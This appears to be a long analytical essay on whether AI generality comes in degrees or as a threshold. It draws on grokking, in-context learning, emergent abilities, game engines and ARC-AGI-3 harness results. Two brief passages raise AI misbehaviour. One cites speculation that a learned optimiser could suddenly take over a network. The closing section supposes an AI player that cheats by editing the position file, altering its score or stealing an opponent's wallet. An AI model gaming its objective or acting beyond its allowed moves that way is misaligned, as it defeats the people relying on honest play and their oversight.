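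This allowed the researchers to test the two methods separately. Keeping only the important frequencies showed how well the circular method worked alone. Removing only those frequencies showed how much the network still relied on memorised answers. Both measures improved continuously before the jump. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the circular method had been growing for a long time, but noise from the memorised answers drowned it out. The jump came during a final "cleanup", when a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

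The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that experimenters can also produce or remove the delay by controlling the size of the starting weights. It adds that researchers usually derive measures like Nanda's from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training, so they can explain a jump more easily than they can predict one.

Ruthenis's theory, that a general core could be present long before it affects behaviour, fits this pattern. A forum essay, *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, argues that a learned optimiser could take over suddenly, because a system that plans could be much simpler than a huge list of memorised responses, and a penalty on complexity might favour it. A commenter answered that the grokking experiments differ too much from the training of language models to supply a mechanism, but thought they pointed to a broader idea, that simple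 general solutions often exist but need many parts of a network to work together. That seems right, and it means a sudden takeover is possible, though not that it is likely.

### A race between two methods

Recent work has explained the thresholds in in-context learning as the result of competing methods, and has also found that generalisation can disappear later in training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the line-fitting task with various numbers of training tasks. At intermediate numbers, the networks first became more like ridge regression and then specialised in their training tasks. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between simplicity and training error that changes during training. Ridge regression has the advantage early on because it is simpler, but memorising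 the training tasks eventually gives a lower training error.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) expresses a similar trade-off as a formula. It treats a network's output as a weighted average of a memorising predictor and a general one. The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the data and how complicated it is. With three adjustable numbers, the formula predicted networks' outputs almost perfectly in three kinds of task. Although the two predictors are different in kind, a network's behaviour can be anywhere between them.

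*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the thresholds. Its tasks were sequences drawn from 10 symbols, and each task had its own fixed probabilities of one symbol following another. A memorising network identifies which training task the sequence comes from and recalls that task's probabilities. A general network counts which symbols have followed the current one earlier in the sequence. The table shows what happened after an early stage in which the networks learned only how common each symbol was.

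| Tasks in training | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network memorises the tasks |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learns the general method, then memorises the tasks if training continues long enough |
| More than about 7,000 | It learns the general method and keeps it |

The lower threshold depends on which method forms first. With 94 tasks, the researchers trained 64 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some soon learned the general method, while others never did. Slowing the growth of the general method roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorising by giving part of the network the identity of the current task raised it tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity, since a network can store and recall only a limited number of sets of probabilities.

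Gibson and colleagues also explain why the general method appears so abruptly. It needs two parts. One attaches to each position a record of the symbol before it, and the other looks for positions where that record matches the current symbol. Both grow slowly and steadily from near zero, while the error hardly changes. But the network divides its attention between positions using exponentials, so a steady increase in a part's strength can have a sudden effect. Suppose one matching position competes with 99 others, and its strength is s while theirs is 0. Its share of the attention is

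eˢ / (eˢ + 99)

| Strength s | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 7 | 92% |

The share rises by 14 percentage points between strengths 1 and 3, and by 43 between 3 and 5. The mechanism doesn't switch from absent to present at any one point, even though a graph of the error would show an abrupt change.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating smaller models' performance. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors replied that many of these sudden gains come from how researchers score answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, a score that counts only exactly correct answers can jump while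 the probability the model gives to each correct word or digit rises smoothly.

If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

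If someone tested only the models at 50%, 70% and 95%, the ability would seem to appear suddenly. The geometric mean jumps in a similar way when a missing ability rises slightly above zero.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a smooth score can also mislead. The Brier score measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Suppose each question has four options and the right answers are evenly spread among them. A model that always puts 100% on option A gets an average score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the same researchers' conclusion that some abilities appear when a model's training error falls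 below a threshold, even on continuous scores. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also finds that jumps remain in some tasks, including modular arithmetic.

Exact-match scores exaggerate jumps, but a smooth score helps only if it measures the ability in question. Scoring also can't explain everything in the small-network experiments, because even the training error, which is a smooth score, drops sharply there.

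### How far the new method reaches

A network that can learn any line-fitting task is more general than one that knows 64 of them, but it may still fail on tasks outside the region its training covered. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* by treating each task as a point on a sphere. They trained networks only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole and tested them on the rest of the sphere. An angle of 90 degrees covers half the sphere, and 180 degrees covers all of it.

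With too few training tasks, the networks failed on new tasks everywhere. With enough tasks from a small region, they solved new ones from that region but did much worse elsewhere. Once the region reached about 120 degrees, they did about equally well on the whole sphere, including the opposite pole. A perfect predictor based on the assumption that every task came from the training region could not have done this, because its estimates would always fall inside that region.

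This change is real, but a 120-degree region covers most of the sphere. It contains about 94% of all points in ten dimensions, which the main experiments used, and 75% in three dimensions, where the transition came at about the same angle. For other kinds of task, the transition came at between about 60 and 135 degrees. Becoming more general again meant losing an advantage, since the networks trained on small regions beat ordinary line-fitting in their own region when they had only a few examples.

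Even the networks that covered the whole sphere had learned to handle only one family of tasks. Goddard and colleagues also list earlier experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a different distribution, when the rule connecting inputs to targets changed, or when the new tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks. They suggest that more varied training might have helped with the first of these failures.

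These experiments give the binary notion some support, because memorising and learning are different methods and a small change in training can decide which one a network ends up with. But a sharp transition within one family of tasks can't establish a threshold for generality as such, because a network that has crossed it can still be extremely narrow. That would require, for instance, that learning the general method in one family suddenly enabled a network to learn unrelated families too. Kirsch's network did generalise from digits to clothing, but it made little progress with photographs. The thresholds in these experiments also moved with the size of the network, the kind of task and even the speed at which two circuits formed.

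A system could also become general gradually while acquiring each of its methods suddenly, because many small jumps could add up to gradual growth. Gibson and colleagues expect a series of transitions as the patterns in the data become more complicated and networks get deeper. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* reports speculation by Nanda and Tom Lieberum that the smooth learning curves of large models are the sum of many sudden improvements.

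## How do the two notions classify game-playing engines and language models?

Each network in those experiments learned a single family of tasks, but most of the dispute about generality concerns larger, more familiar systems. The table applies both notions to nine of them. Someone who holds the graded notion can compare them by what they do as delivered, what it takes to give them a new goal, and whether they cope with unfamiliar rules without more training. The last two columns apply the two tests that defenders of the binary notion have proposed: whether the system is universal in Turing's sense, and whether its internal machinery suits problems in general or only one class of them.

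A dagger marks a verdict inferred from how the system works because no source gives one. The unmarked verdicts on internal structure come from the respondent in the 2023 exchange, and the unmarked verdict on universality comes from Hassabis.

| System | Tasks as delivered | What must change for a new goal | Copes with unseen rules without retraining? | Universal? | General by internal structure? |
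|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Holding a temperature | The setting | No† | No† | No† |
| Deep Blue | Chess | The scoring of positions, and the chips for another game | No | No† | No |
| Stockfish | Chess and close variants | The evaluation, and the search code for another game | No† | No† | No |
| CadiaPlayer, a general game player | Any game its rule language can express | The rules it receives | Yes, within that language | No† | No† |
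| AlphaZero's learning procedure | None until it has trained a player | The game's rules and the layout of inputs and outputs | No, it trains a new player | Only if its networks may grow† | No |
| Chess player trained by AlphaZero | Chess | Its network, by retraining | Untested | No† | No |
| MuZero | None until trained, then one game per player | The game and its rewards, followed by retraining | No† | Only if its networks may grow† | No† |
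| Language model of 2026 without tools | Most tasks that fit into text or pictures | The request | Often | Approximately | Undecided† |
| The same model with tools | The same, and whatever its programs can do | The request | Often | Yes, within its memory† | Undecided† |

### The hand-built systems

The thermostat is among the easiest systems in the table to retarget, since you only have to turn a dial. But all its goals are temperatures, so ease of retargeting is a poor guide to breadth unless we also consider the range of goals.

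The thermostat also causes a problem for the graded notion. Deep Blue can only play chess and a thermostat can only regulate a room's temperature, so a simple count of tasks makes them equally general. Most people would still call Deep Blue more general, but probably because chess is harder, which is a matter of power rather than breadth. A graded ranking is only reliable when one system can do everything the other can and more.

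Deep Blue is narrow under both notions. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls chess programs like it a prime example of narrow AI, and quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's contrast with machines general enough to replace people "across the board". The chess program was not universal, since its users could only play chess with it, but the ordinary IBM computer that controlled Deep Blue's chess chips could run any program. Whether a system is universal therefore depends on where one draws its boundary, and the same problem arises with language models.

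Stockfish is far stronger than Deep Blue was, but their rows in the table are almost the same. Stockfish is slightly more general on the graded notion because it also plays a few chess variants. Replacing its hand-written evaluation with a learned one did not change its entry in any column.

CadiaPlayer is the only game-playing program in the table that can start on an unfamiliar game without retraining. On the graded notion, it is more general than Stockfish or any player that AlphaZero trains, even though it would lose to them at chess. The respondent never discussed such programs but would presumably call CadiaPlayer narrow, because its method suits only games that its rule language can express. The respondent made the same objection to AlphaZero, whose class of games is smaller. If the class can keep growing, the structural test needs a criterion for when it is large enough.

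### AlphaZero and MuZero

Earlier writers disagreed about how general AlphaZero is partly because some were describing the trained player and others the learning procedure. The trained player fits the description in the survey *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), which calls AlphaZero narrow because its skill in one game doesn't carry over to a similar one. On this account, a general program could learn chess and then apply its expertise to shogi without retraining. The learning procedure fits the description in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019), which calls AlphaZero "potentially generalizable", though still a long way from human-level intelligence.

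Somebody could narrow the gap between the two. *Chess AI* (2021) suggests training AlphaZero on several games at once to see how its performance changes. A single network that learned chess, shogi and Go would be a broader player, but it might still fail at a fourth game.

The same distinction matters for MuZero. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human, lists MuZero beside GPT-4 and Claude as "general-purpose AI", a category for systems that can adapt to tasks they weren't specifically trained for, and classes chess programs as narrow AI. The listing makes sense for MuZero's training procedure, which can train on a new game, but not for a finished MuZero player.

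A trained MuZero player is probably less flexible in one respect than a trained AlphaZero player. If the rules of chess changed slightly, AlphaZero's search would at least follow the new rules once a programmer supplied them, whereas MuZero's would keep predicting the old game until someone retrained it. A more general learning procedure can therefore produce a less adaptable player, which a single ranking of AlphaZero and MuZero would not show.

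Universality doesn't help classify either system. The respondent held that all the common types of neural network are Turing-complete if they are large enough, and so could in principle contain a general optimiser. Strictly, this is wrong about any particular AlphaZero player, because its network performs the same fixed number of steps for every position. The claim is more plausible if we can swap in a larger network whenever a problem requires one, but then universality no longer separates AlphaZero from a language model. The respondent didn't use it to separate them. They cared about how easily training would produce a general optimiser inside a network, and the 2023 answer for language models was "not easily".

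### Levels of AGI and its successors

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a well-known classification scheme, the Levels of AGI, in *Position* (2023). It is a grid whose rows rank performance against skilled adults, from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone). It has only two columns, narrow and general, which give breadth. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

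In the current version of their scale, Morris and colleagues classify Deep Blue and AlphaGo as "Exceptional Narrow AI", which means at least as good as 99% of skilled adults (the level was originally called "Virtuoso"). AlphaZero, Stockfish and AlphaFold are one level higher, as "Superhuman Narrow AI". ChatGPT and the other leading language models of 2023 are "Emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues describe these placements as approximate.

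The grid has only two columns, so it can't show that AlphaZero's procedure masters three games and Stockfish's only one. The columns divide a continuous quantity for convenience, so they resemble the binary notion only superficially. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. They explicitly leave aside how it does so, which is the approach the respondent objected to. They expect generality to require a very high share of tasks, though probably less than 100%, and they decline to fix a number.

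Language models appear in both the general and narrow columns. The models of 2023 count as general at the "Emerging" level and, for a few tasks such as writing short essays, as narrow at the next level up. This follows from the definition, because an unchanged system meets a higher standard on fewer tasks.

Later frameworks have mostly changed the scale but kept the engines at the narrow end. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a column called "Broad" between the other two, but keeps Deep Blue, AlphaZero and Stockfish in the narrow one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Deep Blue as an early case of superhuman performance, a level above its place in the grid. The disagreement is only about how well Deep Blue performs its one task.

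The clearest break comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They insist that generality comes in degrees and is not a binary property, and they propose six levels:

- G.0: no task in any domain
- G.1: one task, such as a single game
- G.2: a family of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that need different mental abilities
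- G.4: most human cognitive domains
- G.5: all of them

They put AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving cars at G.2, and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. By their descriptions, AlphaZero's trained players would be at G.1 and its learning procedure arguably at G.2, so these levels can separate the two, which the two-column grid can't do. CadiaPlayer fits less well, because the lower levels require mastery and it was broad without mastering much.

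*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, presents the two schemes side by side and repeats the criticism of the two-column version. Google DeepMind has also moved on from its grid. Its *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a list of cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, with firmer comparisons to human performance. This list is closer to the profile of scores that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend than to a choice between narrow and general. Keep the Future Human describes its categories as points on continuous spectra.

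### Language models at chess

The questioner's 2023 ranking depended on the claim that GPT-3 could play chess, though worse than AlphaZero. Language models have improved since, but they are still much weaker than chess engines.

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a community leaderboard, estimates language models' chess strength from their games against each other and against engines of known rating. In November 2026 the highest-rated language model was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2243, based on only 13 games and with a likely range of 2038 to 2449. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996 after 61 games, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1867 after 11. A program that moves at random has a fixed rating of 400.

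A year earlier such ratings would have been remarkable. Of the models rated in *LLM CHESS* (2025), only OpenAI's o3 did better than the average player on chess.com. But progress has been uneven. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a text-completion model from September 2023, still has the highest rating (1643) of the models on the leaderboard that don't reason before moving. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier chat model from the same family, is rated −500, and fewer than half of its first attempts were legal moves. In 2026 the ratings of OpenAI's models went from 1148 (GPT-5.4) to 378 (GPT-5.5) and then to 1587 (GPT-5.6 Sol), all at the same "high" reasoning setting. Few people would say that GPT-5.5 was less general than a text-completion model from 2023, so strength in one game is a bad guide to breadth, even among one company's models.

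Different tests also give different ratings. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, rate GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, nearly 500 points above its best figure on the leaderboard, though their 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is close to the leaderboard's 2178. They compare these ratings with 2730 for the median grandmaster in fast games on Lichess. *Game Arena* (2026) uses a different scale, on which Gemini 3 Pro had 1325 and Grok 4 had 773 in February 2026, so its ratings can't be compared with the others. More usefully, it found that the models differed mainly after the opening. The models also all favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers added a version of the test with other openings to see how well the models adapt.

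These results fit the questioner's picture of a broad system that is weaker than specialists in their own fields. But a language model that can run programs could install Stockfish, copy its moves and play at its strength. Whether the model would then be a superhuman chess player depends on whether Stockfish counts as part of it.

### Unfamiliar games

Every language model's training data includes a great deal about chess, so chess can't show whether a model can handle unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a better test. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by experiment what the controls do, what the aim is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. The score reflects both the share of games a player solves and how many actions the player uses compared with a human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average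 human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on unpublished games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the conversation when it grew too long.

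On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It also appeared to plan from a model, writing compact notes in its own shorthand about where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to happen in which order. This is close to the planning ability that Ruthenis requires of a general system.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. But once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize calls this a "binary-like pattern", which might seem to support the binary notion. However, the pattern concerns single games, much as the sudden jumps in small networks concerned single families of tasks. A model that learns more and more games could still become general by degrees.

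Commercial games also provide some evidence. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so many of its rules were probably familiar to the model.

ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games are a small sample of such skills. The games always respond to an action in the same way, and each has a definite end, unlike most of the problems people face. The table therefore gives "often" rather than "yes" for unseen rules.

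### Is the harness part of the system?

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that Astra's 99.9% score mostly reflects the software around the model. Its best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. TNW also notes that much of the press, itself included, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness.

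The harness matters, but much of Astra's score is still due to the model. In July 2026 OpenAI had tested Sol with the same two harness features, preserved reasoning and condensed conversations, which raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Those features took Astra to nearly 100%, though the two models played different sets of games, so the scores aren't exactly comparable.

A harness can preserve what the model has worked out or supply knowledge of the task, and these bear differently on generality. The Provider Adapter seems to do only the first, since it holds no solutions to the games. OpenAI says its models have access to their earlier reasoning both in training and in its products. Removing that access is a little like testing AlphaZero's network without its search. People wrote that search, but it is the same for every game and is usually counted as part of AlphaZero.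 By the same reasoning, a harness is part of the system if its designer fixed it before seeing the tasks, but if the designer adjusted it for each game, the score partly reflects the designer's intelligence.

ARC Prize has a reasonable case for reporting the lower figure as well. Its Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under them. A person who had to rely on brief notes would find the games harder but would probably manage. If a model performs far worse when its memory works differently, it is less robust than its best score suggests.

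Other harnesses go further. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The company reported the figure itself, and its harness may do more than store notes. In another set-up, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code and built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle fights and predict where patrols would go. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

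The classification schemes don't settle where a system's boundary lies. Morris and colleagues rate a system by what it could do rather than how people use it, which favours the higher score. They also list Mechanical Turk, a service through which people do small jobs online, as a general non-AI system, but it is general only because it includes people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools the same generality level, G.3, as ChatGPT-3.5 without tools, although they rate Claude higher on autonomy and goal complexity. They leave open when a change of tools turns one agent into another.

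The boundary problem is manageable on the graded notion. Astra with each harness counts as a separate system with its own score, so a careful classification specifies the harness. The problem is harder for the binary notion. If generality is a fact about the model's internal structure, software that only stores the model's reasoning can't create it, so Astra was either already general when it scored 62.7% or still not general when it scored 99.9%. Ruthenis could accept the first option, but then we couldn't use the scores to identify which systems have a general core.

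Tools affect whether a language model counts as universal. Without them, a model that writes out its working can use its own text roughly as Turing's machine uses its tape, but only up to the length of input it can handle. With files and the ability to run code, it can carry out any program that fits in the computer's memory, though, as with Jira, this is not enough to make it a general intelligence.

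### Is a narrow system a slice of a general one?

Some defenders of the binary notion deny that Stockfish is a thin slice of a general intelligence, as one might picture it if generality is a matter of degree. They point out that Stockfish can't change the rules, edit the file that records the position, or steal its opponent's wallet. A superintelligent system that had to win from a hopeless position might do any of these. Its opponent would have to deal with what it did off the board as well as on it, so experience of playing Stockfish would be poor preparation. These defenders also deny that a general system would be a collection of Stockfishes, with one for cooking and another for navigation, because such a collection would leave too much out.

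One objection is that this describes Stockfish's interface. Stockfish can only output chess moves, but a language model connected to a board that accepted only legal moves couldn't edit files either. Human players also look narrow to anyone who sees only their moves.

A recent experiment shows that a chess network's usual outputs can leave out much of the information inside it. Bhaskar and colleagues started with a network from Leela Chess Zero that outputs only scores for the legal moves and the chances of a win, draw or loss. They connected it to a small language model that could read the chess network's internal numbers while generating text. At first they trained only the connections and some new symbols for squares and pieces, leaving both networks unchanged. The combined system learned to answer questions such as which pieces could give check, or what the board would look like after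 several moves. With further training, it explained its own moves in English and reached a rating of 2697.

The chess network contained much more than its normal outputs revealed, but everything recovered from it was about chess. A new interface would do even less for Stockfish. Even with access to the file that records the position, Stockfish wouldn't cheat, because its search considers only chess moves and can't represent a file or the effects of editing one. The interface reply is therefore only partly right. A language model whose interface allows only chess moves can return to its other tasks without retraining once someone removes the restriction, but Stockfish would have to be rewritten as a different program to do those tasks.

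That difference is large, but it needn't be one of kind. Stockfish lacks a wider set of actions to consider and a way to predict their effects, and systems can have more or less of both. MuZero learns to predict the effects of whatever actions its environment offers. If one of those actions altered the score, a MuZero player could probably learn to use it, and it would then be cheating while still useless at everything else. Astra's behaviour in PRO-LONG suggests that a general system may well rely on narrow optimisers like those in the collection of Stockfishes, provided it can write a new one when it meets a new game.
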